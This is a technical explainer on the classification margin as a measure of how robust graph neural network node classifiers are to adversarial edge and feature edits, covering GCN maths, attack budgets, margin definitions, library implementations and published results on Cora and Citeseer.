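# The classification margin as a measure of how robust node classifiers are to adversarial perturbation

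## Classifying nodes in a graph, and how the graph can be perturbed

Node classification means predicting a class for each node in a graph from the node's own description, its links to other nodes, and the classes of a few nodes that are already labelled. In a citation network, the usual example, the nodes are papers, an edge joins two papers when one cites the other, and a paper's class is its topic. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the graph, chosen to make the classifier predict the wrong class.

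*Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how an attacker might choose its edits, using a paper in the citation network Cora titled "A Non-linear Information Maximisation Algorithm that Performs Blind Separation". A language model chooses which link to delete by finding the neighbour closest in subject, which is another paper about blind separation. From a list of dissimilar papers, it then picks "Type Inheritance in Strongly Typed Genetic Programming" as the paper to link to instead. After these edits, a classifier that relies on citations has less evidence for the right topic and some evidence for a wrong one. The predicted topic changes if these edits, or a few more like them, shift the evidence enough.

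The classification margin of a node is the score the classifier gives the true class minus the highest score it gives any wrong class. The margin is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. Comparing the margin before and after edits to the graph shows how much the edits changed the classifier's relative scores, even when the predicted class stayed the same.

### Learning from a few labels

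Two matrices describe the graph. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix $X$ has one row per node. In Cora, each row has 1,433 entries, one for each word in a dictionary, and an entry is 1 if the paper contains that word.

The task is designed to provide few labels. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) trained on 20 labelled papers per topic, or 140 of the 2,708 papers in Cora. Training also uses the words and links of the other papers, and only their labels are missing. This is called transductive learning. In image classification, by contrast, the test images are usually withheld until training is over. This difference affects what an attacker can do.

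Links help classify papers because papers tend to cite others on the same topic, a tendency called homophily. When a paper's own words are ambiguous, its neighbours' words may make its topic clearer.

### The two-layer graph convolutional network

A graph neural network (GNN) computes each node's prediction from the node's own features and those of nearby nodes. The standard example is the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling, which in its two-layer form is a single line:

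$$Z = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\left(\hat{A} X W^{(0)}\right) W^{(1)}\right)$$

The matrix $\hat{A}$ does the neighbour averaging. To build it, one first links every node to itself, so that a node's own features count alongside its neighbours', and then divides each entry by the square root of the product of the two nodes' degrees:

$$\hat{A}_{uv} = \frac{\tilde{A}_{uv}}{\sqrt{\tilde{d}_u \tilde{d}_v}}, \qquad \tilde{A} = A + I$$

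Here $\tilde{d}_u$ is the number of links node $u$ has, counting the link to itself. Multiplying $X$ by $\hat{A}$ replaces each paper's word vector with a weighted sum of its own vector and its neighbours', with weights that need not add up to one. Take a paper with links to three other papers, so $\tilde{d} = 4$. Its own words get a weight of 1/4. A neighbour with no other links gets $1/\sqrt{4 \cdot 2}$, or about 0.35, which is about seven times the weight of a neighbour with 99 links, $1/\sqrt{4 \cdot 100} = 0.05$.

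The weight matrix $W^{(0)}$ then turns the 1,433 mixed word values into a much shorter list of hidden values, and the ReLU function replaces every negative value with zero. In the second round, $\hat{A}$ mixes each node's hidden values with those of its neighbours, and $W^{(1)}$ turns the result into one number per class. These numbers are the logits, or raw class scores, and they can take any value.

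Softmax converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of a node into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k} e^{z_k}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest logit, which also has the largest probability. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 10 to all three logits doesn't change these probabilities. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 keeps the ranking but raises the top probability to 0.87, so two models can predict the same class for every node and still give quite different probabilities.

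All nodes share the weight matrices $W^{(0)}$ and $W^{(1)}$. Training chooses values for them that give the labelled nodes a high probability for their true class. It does this by minimising the cross-entropy, which is the sum over labelled nodes of minus the logarithm of that probability. Kipf and Welling ran gradient descent for at most 200 passes over the graph and stopped early if the loss on 500 validation papers failed to fall for ten passes in a row.

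### How an edit in one place moves a prediction elsewhere

Two rounds of averaging make the prediction for a paper depend on papers up to two links away. Suppose paper $v$ cites $u$, and $u$ cites $w$. The first round mixes $w$'s words into the hidden values of $u$, and the second mixes the hidden values of $u$ into the logits of $v$. Changing a word in $w$ can therefore shift the logits of $v$, even if $v$ and its links stay the same. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning* (Zügner and Günnemann, 2019) attributes this weakness to the same propagation that makes graph convolution accurate. In contrast, once an ordinary image classifier is trained, its output for one picture does not depend on the pixels of another.

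Adding an edge affects a node's classification in more ways than changing a feature does. A new edge from $v$ to a paper $x$ brings in misleading evidence from the words of $x$ and, in the second round, from those of $x$'s other neighbours. It also raises the degree of $v$, which reduces the weight of the existing evidence. When a paper goes from three links to four, the weight of its own words in each round falls from 1/4 to 1/5, and the weight of each old neighbour falls by about 11%.

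An edge outside $v$'s immediate neighbourhood can also affect the prediction for $v$. If $w$, two links away from $v$, gains a link to a paper further out, the degree of $w$ rises and its words count for less in that prediction, even though the more distant paper's words are not used in it.

### Edits and the budget

Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, distinguish structure attacks, which change $A$, from feature attacks, which change $X$. Both consist of flips. A structure attack turns a 0 in the adjacency matrix into a 1 (adding an edge) or a 1 into a 0 (removing one), and a feature attack does the same to an entry in a node's word vector. The budget $\Delta$ caps the total:

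$$\sum_{u}\sum_{i}\left|X_{ui}-X'_{ui}\right| + \sum_{u<v}\left|A_{uv}-A'_{uv}\right| \le \Delta$$

The primes mark the changed graph. Each edge occupies two entries of $A$, one for each direction, and the condition $u<v$ makes it count once. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (Ngo, Alom and colleagues, 2026) still uses the same formula. Some researchers add a per-node limit to the overall limit, so that an attacker cannot concentrate all its edits on one node.

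The formula counts edits only when features are 0 or 1. *Backdoor or Manipulation?* (2025) notes that PubMed, another citation network, describes its papers with TF-IDF weights. These real numbers increase with how often a word occurs in a paper and decrease with how common the word is across the collection. An attacker has to choose how much to change each weight, so the first sum measures the size of the changes rather than their number.

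Even a small perturbation budget can allow a very large number of graphs. Cora has 3,665,278 pairs of papers, and each pair could gain or lose an edge, so exactly two edge edits allow about 6.7 trillion different graphs. Restricting the two edits to one paper's own links reduces the number to about 3.7 million, which a computer can check one by one, but five edits to that paper's links allow about 1.2 quadrillion.

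Edits that stay within the budget can still look odd, so Zügner and colleagues impose two further conditions. The perturbed graph's degree distribution has to pass a statistical test against the original, and a paper may gain a word only if that word has appeared often enough alongside the words the paper already has. Neither condition ensures that the paper's real topic stays the same.

Attackers can also add nodes. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *S-GAP*, distinguish graph modification, which edits existing nodes and edges, from graph injection, which adds new nodes with their own text and links without changing the existing graph. In a citation network, anyone can inject a node by publishing a paper that cites the target. This gives the target a new edge because the standard datasets ignore the direction of citations. The budget formula above covers modification, but a budget for injection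 has to count the new nodes and their edges.

### Evasion and poisoning

In an evasion attack the model trains on the clean graph, its weights stay fixed, and the attacker changes the graph afterwards. In a poisoning attack the attacker changes the graph first and the model trains on the result. Günnemann, in *Graph Neural Networks*, writes both as one optimisation problem. The attacker looks for a graph $\hat{G}$ in the set $\Phi(G)$ of permitted changes that maximises some objective $O$, such as the probability of a wrong class:

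$$\max_{\hat{G}\in\Phi(G)} O\left(f_{\theta^*}(\hat{G})\right)$$

In evasion, the weights $\theta^*$ minimise the training loss on the original graph $G$ and stay fixed when the graph is edited. In poisoning, they minimise the loss on the perturbed graph $\hat{G}$, so evaluating a candidate edit exactly would require retraining the model. Poisoning also removes the two-link limit on an edit's reach, because even a distant edit can change the weights, which apply to every node.

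Günnemann considers poisoning the more natural choice for transductive learning, because the nodes to classify are already in the graph when training starts. Zügner and colleagues call evasion unrealistic in that setting. That seems too strong for a deployed system whose owner does not retrain after every new citation. Evasion is also useful in practice because it isolates the effect of the edits on a prediction.

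### Which nodes the attacker edits, and which it aims at

Zügner and colleagues distinguish the target node, whose prediction the attacker wants to change, from the attacker nodes, which the attacker can edit. In a direct attack, the target is the only attacker node. In an influencer attack, or indirect attack, the attacker can edit only other nodes, typically the target's neighbours. For example, a fraudster who has hijacked several accounts might use them to change how the system classifies an account the fraudster doesn't control.

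For indirect attacks, Zügner and colleagues require at least one end of every changed edge to be an attacker node. Read literally, this lets an influencer add an edge to the target itself. Günnemann's later, stricter wording does not allow changes to the target. Two indirect attacks with the same budget may therefore permit different changes.

Attacks also differ in how many predictions they try to change. A local attack targets one node, so a researcher who tests fifty targets computes fifty separate sets of edits, each starting from the clean graph. A global attack tries to lower accuracy over many nodes with a single changed graph, so all the edits share one budget, usually a small percentage of the edges. For Cora, which has 5,278 edges, *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) calculates that a 5% budget allows 263 edits, which the attacker can place anywhere. The average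 paper in Cora has about four links, so a global attacker with no limit per node could make far more edits to one paper's links than the paper has neighbours.

The terminology is inconsistent. Zügner and Günnemann call attacks on a single node "targeted". In other fields, a targeted attack pushes a prediction towards one chosen wrong class. Li and colleagues follow that usage and call their attacks on single papers "untargeted", because any wrong topic counts as a success. Günnemann uses "local" and "global" to avoid the clash. In these terms, the edits to the blind-separation paper are a direct, local evasion attack with a chosen wrong class.

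### The citation graphs

Much of the evidence about margins comes from three citation networks. Kipf and Welling give these sizes:

| Graph | Papers | Links | Topics | Word features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 2,708 | 5,429 | 7 | 1,433 |
| Citeseer | 3,327 | 4,732 | 6 | 3,703 |
| PubMed | 19,717 | 44,338 | 3 | 500 |

Cora contains machine-learning papers on topics such as neural networks, genetic algorithms and reinforcement learning. Citeseer covers computer science more broadly, including databases and information retrieval, and the PubMed papers are about diabetes.

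The counts vary between sources. *Semi-Supervised Learning on Graphs Based on Local Label Distributions* (2018) lists 5,278 links for Cora, and *TAGLAS* (2024) lists 10,556, twice as many, apparently because it counts each link in both directions. Cora-ML, a different graph with a similar name, causes more confusion, and margins measured on it are not directly comparable with margins measured on Cora. Zügner and colleagues use Cora-ML and Citeseer but keep only the largest connected part of each graph, which leaves 2,810 papers and 7,981 links in Cora-ML and 2,110 papers and 3,757 links in Citeseer. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) names these two datasets as the most widely used in this literature.

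All of these graphs are small. Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, described the graphs in earlier robustness studies as "tiny" and noted that researchers often treated PubMed as large. Researchers use small graphs partly because many attacks store a value for every pair of nodes, which takes around 20 GB of memory on PubMed and grows with the square of the number of nodes. Geisler and colleagues avoided this by working on a random sample of pairs at a time, and ran local attacks on a graph of 111 million nodes. Ngo and colleagues (2026) still test on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed, alongside one large benchmark graph and two graphs, Squirrel and Chameleon, in which linked nodes tend to belong to different classes.

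## Computing the margin of one node

The usual definition in this field comes from Zügner and colleagues, who in 2018 plotted the classification margin of every target node before and after an attack. For a node $v$ with true class $y$, it is

$$M(v) = p_y - \max_{c \neq y} p_c$$

where $p_c$ is the softmax probability the classifier gives to class $c$. The true class here is the ground-truth label, meaning the topic listed in the dataset, whatever topic the classifier predicts. Benchmark graphs supply this label for test nodes as well, and training simply ignores it. Someone running a classifier on papers with no labels would have to guess $y$ first.

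To compute $M$, one runs the classifier on the whole graph (the node's neighbours affect its output), takes the node's row of probabilities, and subtracts the largest wrong-class entry from the true-class entry. Then one does the same on the changed graph. Suppose a Cora paper belongs to neural networks, and an attacker links it to two papers about genetic algorithms, one after the other. With invented probabilities, the calculation might look like this:

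| Topic | Clean graph | After one edit | After two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks (true class) | 0.62 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Probabilistic methods | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Genetic algorithms | 0.05 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| Other four topics, in total | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| **Margin $M$** | **0.41** | **0.18** | **−0.09** |

On the clean graph, the highest-scoring wrong class is probabilistic methods, so $M = 0.62 - 0.21 = 0.41$. After the first edit, the highest-scoring wrong class is genetic algorithms, and $M = 0.45 - 0.27 = 0.18$. The classifier still predicts the right topic, but the margin has fallen by more than half. The second edit makes the margin negative and changes the prediction to genetic algorithms.

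The strongest wrong class has to be found again on each graph. Someone who kept using probabilistic methods as the wrong class would get $0.34 - 0.14 = 0.20$ after the second edit and wrongly conclude that the classifier was still right. Geisler and colleagues write the margin in an equivalent form that makes this mistake less likely. They subtract each wrong-class probability from the true-class probability and take the smallest difference.

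In a poisoning test, some of the difference between the columns may be due to retraining rather than to the edits.

### Sign, range and ties

The sign shows whether the prediction is right, and it can be negative before any attack, because classifiers make mistakes on clean graphs too.

Since $M$ is the difference between two probabilities, it lies between −1 and 1. It is close to 1 when the true class has almost all the probability, and close to −1 when a single wrong class does. A value near 0 means that the true class and the most probable wrong class have nearly equal probabilities, whether both are about 0.49 or about 0.15. Softmax never gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1, so $M$ never reaches either limit in exact arithmetic, although a computer may round it to 1.

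Conventions differ for $M = 0$, where the true class ties with the highest-scoring other class. Zügner and colleagues call a target misclassified when its margin is below 0 and don't mention ties. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2026), which is about classifying whole graphs, requires a margin above 0 for a correct classification. *Reachability-Based Formal Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Node and Edge Features* (2026), also about whole graphs, still counts a prediction as robust if another class ties with it.

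Exact ties are rare in practice, but the GCN formula in the previous section produces one for any node with no links and no words. The formula has no constant terms, so such a node gets a logit of 0 for every class, which makes its class probabilities equal and its margin 0. Whether the node counts as correctly classified depends on how the software breaks ties, for example by picking the first class in the list.

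### An older use of the same formula

Learning theorists were using the term "classification margin" for almost the same quantity twenty years earlier. In *Boosting the Margin*, Schapire, Freund and colleagues (1998) studied classifiers that combine the weighted votes of many simpler ones, with weights that add up to 1. The margin of an example is the total weight of the votes for the correct label minus the largest total for any single incorrect label. This is the formula for $M$ with vote shares in place of softmax probabilities. It has the same range and is positive exactly when the vote is correct.

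Researchers tried to use margins to explain a puzzle about AdaBoost, a method that adds simple classifiers one at a time and concentrates each new one on the examples that the earlier ones misclassified. On a dataset of letters, five decision trees classified every training example correctly, yet the test error kept falling, from 8.4% with five trees to 3.1% with 1,000. Training error could not explain this because it was already zero, but the margins were still changing. About 7.7% of the training examples had a margin below 0.5 with five trees, and none did with 100.

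Schapire and colleagues proved an upper limit on the error on new examples that depends partly on how many training examples have small margins, though they say the limit is too loose to give useful numbers. Intuitively, when an example has a large margin, a small change to the voting weights is unlikely to change its label, so a simpler set of weights would do nearly as well. They trace the idea that larger margins help on new data to Vladimir Vapnik, whose work on it led to support vector machines.

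That argument considers changes to the classifier while the example stays fixed. An evasion attack changes the example instead, so the theorem does not show that a node with a large margin can withstand edits to the graph. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* extends this theory to both kinds of change. It replaces each graph with the permitted perturbation that gives the lowest margin, then bounds how much that margin can move when the weights change.

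Zügner and colleagues do not cite the 1998 paper, so it isn't clear whether they took the term from it. Later work on graphs generally cites their paper.

### Which scores to subtract

Zügner and colleagues use two different margins in the same paper. The results they report are differences between probabilities, but their attack looks for the graph that maximises a difference between log-probabilities:

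$$\max_{c \neq y}\; \ln p_c - \ln p_y$$

The order of subtraction is also reversed, so a higher value is better for the attacker and a positive one means success.

Log-probabilities and logits give the same difference. The logarithm of a softmax probability is the logit minus a term that is the same for every class, and this term cancels:

$$\ln p_y - \ln p_c = \Big(z_y - \ln\sum_k e^{z_k}\Big) - \Big(z_c - \ln\sum_k e^{z_k}\Big) = z_y - z_c$$

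This leaves only two margins to tell apart, the probability margin $M$ and the logit margin

$$m(v) = z_y - \max_{c \neq y} z_c$$

Because of the cancellation, Zügner and colleagues can leave out the softmax when they compute their attack on a surrogate model, a GCN without the ReLU step. The surrogate is then a product of matrices, which they can update quickly after each candidate edit.

In *Cost Aware Untargeted Poisoning Attack Against Graph Neural Networks*, Han, Lai and colleagues (2023) compute the margin as a difference between logits and describe this as the common definition. Geisler and colleagues use probabilities when they analyse which nodes an attack has moved, but logits in the loss used by one of their attacks.

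Some papers define the margin without specifying which kind of score it uses. In *Bayesian graph convolutional neural networks for semi-supervised classification*, Zhang, Pal and colleagues (2018) subtract entries of a "classification score vector" without saying what the scores are. Their average clean margin for an ordinary GCN on Cora is 0.557, which would be possible with either kind of score. Ngo and colleagues (2026) define the margin in their benchmark on the model's "output score". A few lines earlier, they describe the same function as predicting a probability distribution over the classes, so they probably mean $M$.

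### True label or predicted label

The margin can compare the other classes with either the node's true class or the class the classifier predicted on the clean graph. Zügner and colleagues allow either when they define the attacker's problem, but use the true class when they report results.

When the margin is computed for the predicted class, its value on the clean graph is the highest probability minus the second highest, which is never negative. It can become negative after an attack if the class stays fixed at the original prediction. Choosing the top class again on the changed graph would hide the attack's success. In the example above, this would give a positive margin of $0.43 - 0.34 = 0.09$ after the second edit, even though the classifier now gets the node wrong.

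The true-label margin is positive when the prediction is correct, and the predicted-label margin is positive when the prediction is the same as on the clean graph. The two margins are equal for any node that the classifier gets right on the clean graph, but they differ for a node it gets wrong there. Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.30 on the clean graph and a wrong class has 0.60. The true-label margin is −0.30 and the predicted-label margin is 0.30. If the edits then moved the prediction to the true class, the true-label margin would become positive and the predicted-label margin would become negative.

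An attacker often has to use the predicted class, because the labels of the target nodes are hidden. Han and colleagues define their margin with the true label, but their attack uses pseudo-labels, which are the surrogate model's predictions. The formal verification work on whole graphs mentioned above also uses the predicted class, since it checks whether a prediction can change, which doesn't require the true label.

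| Source | Scores | Class compared with the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Zügner and colleagues, reported results | Probabilities | True |
| Zügner and colleagues, attack | Log-probabilities or logits | True or predicted |
| Zhang and colleagues | Not specified | True |
| Geisler and colleagues, analysis | Probabilities | True |
| Geisler and colleagues, attack loss | Logits | True |
| Han and colleagues, definition | Logits | True |
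| Ngo and colleagues | "Output score", probably probabilities | True |

### How the two margins are related

Write $p$ for the probability of the true class and $s$ for the probability of the strongest wrong class. The logit margin is the logarithm of their ratio:

$$m = \ln p - \ln s = \ln\frac{p}{s}$$

Rearranging gives $s = p\,e^{-m}$, and subtracting this from $p$ gives the probability margin:

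$$M = p - s = p\left(1 - e^{-m}\right)$$

$M$ and $m$ therefore always have the same sign, and adversarial accuracy is the same with either. Their sizes can differ greatly because $M$ also depends on $p$.

With two classes, $m$ determines $p$. The wrong class has everything the true class lacks, so $s = 1 - p$ and $p = 1/(1 + e^{-m})$. Substituting this gives

$$M = \frac{1 - e^{-m}}{1 + e^{-m}} = \tanh\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)$$

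This curve is steep around 0 and nearly flat at both ends. When $m$ falls from 1 to 0, $M$ falls from 0.46 to 0, but when $m$ falls from 5 to 4, $M$ falls only from 0.987 to 0.964. An attack can therefore change the logits of a confidently classified node a lot while barely changing its probability margin. But the curve always rises, so both margins rank nodes in the same order when there are only two classes, as in Polblogs, a network of political blogs that researchers often use alongside the citation graphs.

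With more than two classes, the margin also depends on how the wrong classes share the remaining probability, $1 - p$. If one class has all of it, then $s = 1 - p$ and $M$ is as low as it can be for that $p$. If the $K - 1$ wrong classes share it equally, then $s = (1-p)/(K-1)$ and $M$ is as high as it can be. So

$$2p - 1 \;\le\; M \;\le\; \frac{Kp - 1}{K - 1}$$

On Cora, which has seven classes, a node with $p = 0.4$ can have a margin anywhere from −0.20 to 0.30, so $p$ alone is not enough to tell whether the prediction is right. At $p = 0.9$ the range is only 0.80 to 0.88, so the margin adds little information beyond $p$. The margin is always positive when $p > 1/2$ and always negative when $p < 1/K$.

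Fixing $m$ instead of $p$ also leaves a range. For a positive $m$, the highest possible $M$ is the two-class value $\tanh(m/2)$, which it approaches when the remaining classes have almost no probability. The lowest occurs when all the wrong classes tie:

$$\frac{1 - e^{-m}}{1 + (K-1)e^{-m}} \;\le\; M \;\le\; \tanh\left(\frac{m}{2}\right)$$

For $m = 1$ and seven classes, this allows any $M$ from about 0.20 to 0.46.

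As a result, the two margins can rank nodes in opposite orders. Take two papers in a graph with seven topics:

| | True class | Wrong classes | $M$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First paper | 0.50 | 0.30, 0.20, and almost nothing for the other four | 0.20 | 0.51 |
| Second paper | 0.28 | 0.12 for each of the six | 0.16 | 0.85 |

The first paper has the larger probability margin, but the second has the larger logit margin. The second paper's true class is more than twice as probable as any other class, but its probability margin is small because all the probabilities are small.

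The order of the nodes matters when a researcher uses margins to choose among them. Ngo and colleagues, for instance, include among their targets the ten correctly classified nodes with the highest margins and the ten with the lowest. Two laboratories following that rule could attack different nodes if one used $M$ and the other used $m$.

Multiplying every logit by the same positive number multiplies $m$ by that number and changes $M$ in a less regular way. This matters when interpreting either margin as confidence.

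### Computing it in code

The following pseudocode computes both margins from the logits of one node. Setting the true class's score to minus infinity excludes that class from the search for the highest-scoring wrong class.

```
function margins(z, y):          # z: logits of one node, y: true class
    p = softmax(z)
    wrong_p = copy(p);  wrong_p[y] = -infinity
    wrong_z = copy(z);  wrong_z[y] = -infinity
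    M = p[y] - max(wrong_p)
    m = z[y] - max(wrong_z)
    return M, m

before = margins(model(A, X)[v], y)
after  = margins(model(A_new, X_new)[v], y)
```

For a poisoning test, the last line must use a model trained on the changed graph. In both cases, the model should be in evaluation mode. Many GNNs use dropout, which sets randomly chosen hidden values to zero during training. If dropout stays on, the margin will vary between runs even without an attack.

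Existing libraries differ in the input they expect and in the sign of the result. The `classification_margin` function in DeepRobust, a library of attacks and defences, returns $M$ for one node. It exponentiates the model's output, so it expects log-probabilities. Given raw logits of 2, 1 and 0, it returns 4.67 instead of the correct 0.42, an obvious error because $M$ can't exceed 1. Logits of −2, −3 and −4 give the same probabilities, but the function returns 0.09, which looks plausible. The sign is right in both cases, so checking adversarial accuracy wouldn't reveal the mistake.

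DeepRobust also excludes the true class from the search for the strongest wrong class by setting its probability to 0 rather than to minus infinity. This works because probabilities are never negative. The code would have to change for logits, because if they were all negative, the search would return the true class's 0 as the maximum.

PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.contrib.nn.models.rbcd_attack* sets the true class's score to minus infinity before finding the highest other score, and accepts any kind of score. It then subtracts the true class's score from that highest score, so a positive result means the node is misclassified. The option `prob_margin` applies softmax first and returns $-M$, averaged over the selected nodes. It works on both logits and log-probabilities because softmax turns them into the same probabilities. If a model already outputs probabilities,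 softmax would be applied twice, and probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 would give a margin of about 0.15 instead of 0.42.

An example script for the library, which Debian distributes, restores the margin's usual sign by negating the loss. It trains a GNN on Cora, attacks one node with a budget of two edge edits, and prints the node's margin before and after the attack.

GreatX, another library for testing the robustness of GNNs, has a function `margin_loss` that returns the average of $-\tanh(m)$. This differs from the two-class formula in that it has the opposite sign and does not halve $m$. At $m = 1$ it gives −0.76, whereas the two-class $M$ is 0.46. The library's gradient-based attack also takes its labels from the surrogate model unless the user asks for the true ones. The loss is meant for choosing edits, so a researcher who wants to report margins should compute them separately,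 using the model's output and the true labels.

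## What the margin shows that accuracy does not

Accuracy is the share of nodes whose margin is above zero, so it can be calculated from the margins. The margins can't be recovered from accuracy, because accuracy depends only on the sign of each one. A node whose margin falls from 0.90 to 0.02 counts the same as one that stays at 0.90, and a misclassified node at −0.02 counts the same as one at −0.95.

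Many experiments follow Zügner and colleagues in attacking 40 target nodes, so each node accounts for 2.5 percentage points of accuracy. Accuracy stays at 100% when an attack lowers all 40 margins from 0.9 to 0.1, but falls to 97.5% when an attack changes only one margin, from 0.01 to −0.01.

On the Chameleon graph, Ngo and colleagues found that GNNGuard, a defence that prunes edges it treats as suspicious, removed every edge, and the misclassification rate was zero under all the attacks. A defence that left every target barely classified correctly would also have had a rate of zero. The margins would distinguish the two cases, because a fixed model that discards all edges, including the attacker's, gives each node the same margin before and after an attack on the edges.

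A change in margin that leaves the predicted class the same still matters when people act on the scores as well as the class. *The Confidence Trap* (Dang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks that change a GNN's confidence in its prediction for a node but not the predicted class, so accuracy stays the same. One version minimises the predicted-label margin. In one example, a fraudster connects to both fraudulent and legitimate users, and the fraud score drops from 99% to 60%. With two classes, the margin falls from 0.98 to 0.20. The system still predicts fraud, but the score may now be too low for an automatic response, in which case someone has to review the case by hand.

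### How an average can mislead

Researchers often summarise margins as a mean, which loses the one thing that accuracy keeps. Take two models, each tested on ten nodes:

| | Margins after the attack | Mean | Median | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | Ten at 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 100% |
| Model B | Seven at 0.9, three at −0.3 | 0.54 | 0.9 | 70% |

Neither the mean margin nor the accuracy is enough to describe both models. Model B has more than ten times model A's mean margin but gets three nodes wrong. If every margin fell by another 0.1, model A would get all ten nodes wrong, while model B would still get seven right.

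The two numbers do constrain each other. Let $a$ be the accuracy as a fraction and $\bar{M}$ the mean probability margin. Each correctly classified node has a margin between 0 and 1, and each misclassified node has one between −1 and 0, so

$$a - 1 \;\le\; \bar{M} \;\le\; a, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \bar{M} \;\le\; a \;\le\; 1 + \bar{M}$$

A mean margin of 0.54 is compatible with any accuracy from 54% to 100%. This range is narrower when the mean is close to −1 or 1.

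No such limits hold for the logit margin because it has no maximum. If nine nodes have $m = -1$ and the tenth has $m = 20$, the mean is 1.1 and the accuracy is 10%. The median, −1, is a better summary here than the mean.

### Margins with and without a defence

In *Adversarial Examples on Graph Data* (2019), Wu, Wang and colleagues measured margin and accuracy on the same 40 nodes. They picked the ten nodes with the highest prediction scores, the ten with the lowest and 20 at random. They then changed the graph, retrained a GCN on it and computed each chosen node's probability margin.

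They compared four attacks. FGSM chooses edits using the gradient of the training loss, and JSMA uses the gradient of the class scores. Gradients describe the effect of very small changes, but an edge can only be present or absent, so their own attack, IG-JSMA, averages the gradient over several steps between 0 (no edge) and 1 (an edge). The fourth attack, Nettack, is by Zügner and colleagues.

Wu and colleagues noticed that the attacks mostly add edges between dissimilar nodes, so before training, their defence removes every edge between two papers that have no words in common. This left accuracy on clean graphs almost unchanged, from 80.9% to 80.7% on Cora-ML and from 69.5% to 69.6% on Citeseer.

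Before any attack, the selected nodes had a mean margin of 0.693 on Cora-ML and 0.636 on Citeseer. The graph called Cora-ML may really be Cora, because the sizes listed for it (2,708 nodes and 5,429 edges) are Cora's. After the attacks, the results were as follows, with accuracy converted to percentages:

| Graph | Attack | Margin, no defence | Accuracy, no defence | Margin, with defence | Accuracy, with defence |
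|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | FGSM | −0.833 ± 0.210 | 2.5% | 0.299 ± 0.741 | 62.5% |
| Cora-ML | JSMA | −0.828 ± 0.225 | 0% | 0.419 ± 0.567 | 77.5% |
| Cora-ML | Nettack | −0.839 ± 0.343 | 2.5% | 0.242 ± 0.728 | 60.0% |
| Cora-ML | IG-JSMA | −0.897 ± 0.114 | 0% | 0.397 ± 0.553 | 75.0% |
| Citeseer | FGSM | −0.777 ± 0.279 | 2.5% | 0.451 ± 0.489 | 82.5% |
| Citeseer | JSMA | −0.806 ± 0.186 | 5.0% | 0.501 ± 0.531 | 77.5% |
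| Citeseer | Nettack | −0.787 ± 0.332 | 2.5% | 0.421 ± 0.468 | 77.5% |
| Citeseer | IG-JSMA | −0.876 ± 0.186 | 2.5% | 0.495 ± 0.507 | 80.0% |

The original caption labels the accuracy figures "error rates (%)", but the column heading and the text label them accuracy. By the limits above, a mean margin of −0.833 allows an accuracy of at most 16.7%, so the 0.025 printed beside it must be an accuracy of 2.5%. If it were an error rate, 97.5% of the nodes would be classified correctly and the mean margin could not be below −0.025.

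Without the defence, accuracy hardly distinguishes the attacks, because the classifier gets at least 38 of the 40 nodes wrong under each of them. The margins still differ, and IG-JSMA has the lowest mean on both graphs. On Cora-ML, IG-JSMA and JSMA both fool the classifier on every target, but the mean margin is 0.07 lower with IG-JSMA. That isn't strong evidence of a better attack, because the gap is only about 1.7 standard errors if the ± figures are standard deviations over the nodes and the two sets of margins are treated as independent. Both attacks had the same targets, so comparing their margins node by node would be more informative.

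With the defence, most predictions are right again, but the mean margins stay well below their clean values. On Citeseer, which attack did more damage also depends on the measure. JSMA leaves a higher mean margin than FGSM (0.501 against 0.451), but the classifier gets fewer nodes right after JSMA (31 against 33). None of the four attacks takes the defence into account, so these figures apply only to attackers who don't know about it.

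Wu and colleagues also argue that the remaining errors are much less confident, because the margins increased, and that people are therefore more likely to catch them in manual checks. The averages don't establish this. In the Nettack test on Cora-ML, the mean rose from −0.839 to 0.242 largely because 23 more nodes were right. To find out about the 16 that were still wrong, one can use the standard deviation, again assuming it is taken over the nodes:

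$$\text{mean of } M^2 \approx 0.728^2 + 0.242^2 \approx 0.59$$

Since $M$ lies between −1 and 1, $|M|$ is at least as large as $M^2$, so the mean of $|M|$ is at least 0.59. Subtracting the mean of $M$ and halving the result shows that the negative margins have an average size of at least 0.17 when spread over all 40 nodes. This puts the average margin of the misclassified nodes at about −0.43 or lower. The 24 correct nodes can add at most 0.6 to the mean of $M$, so the average for the misclassified nodes can be no lower than about −0.90. Without the defence, that average was about −0.87, so the remaining errors may have been anywhere from about half as confident as before to just as confident.

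### Random edits and a positive mean

Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary GCN with a Bayesian version, which averages its predictions over many graphs that resemble the observed one. They made random edits instead of searching for the most damaging ones. For a target with $d$ links, they removed $(d+2)/2$ of those links and added the same number to nodes of other classes, so a target with four links would lose three and gain three. They made five such graphs for each of 40 targets and retrained the models each time.

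| Graph | Model | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Mean margin, clean | Mean margin, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | GCN | 85.55% | 55.5% | 0.557 | 0.152 |
| Cora | Bayesian GCN | 86.5% | 69.5% | 0.616 | 0.387 |
| Citeseer | GCN | 88.5% | 43.0% | 0.448 | 0.014 |
| Citeseer | Bayesian GCN | 87.0% | 66.5% | 0.507 | 0.335 |

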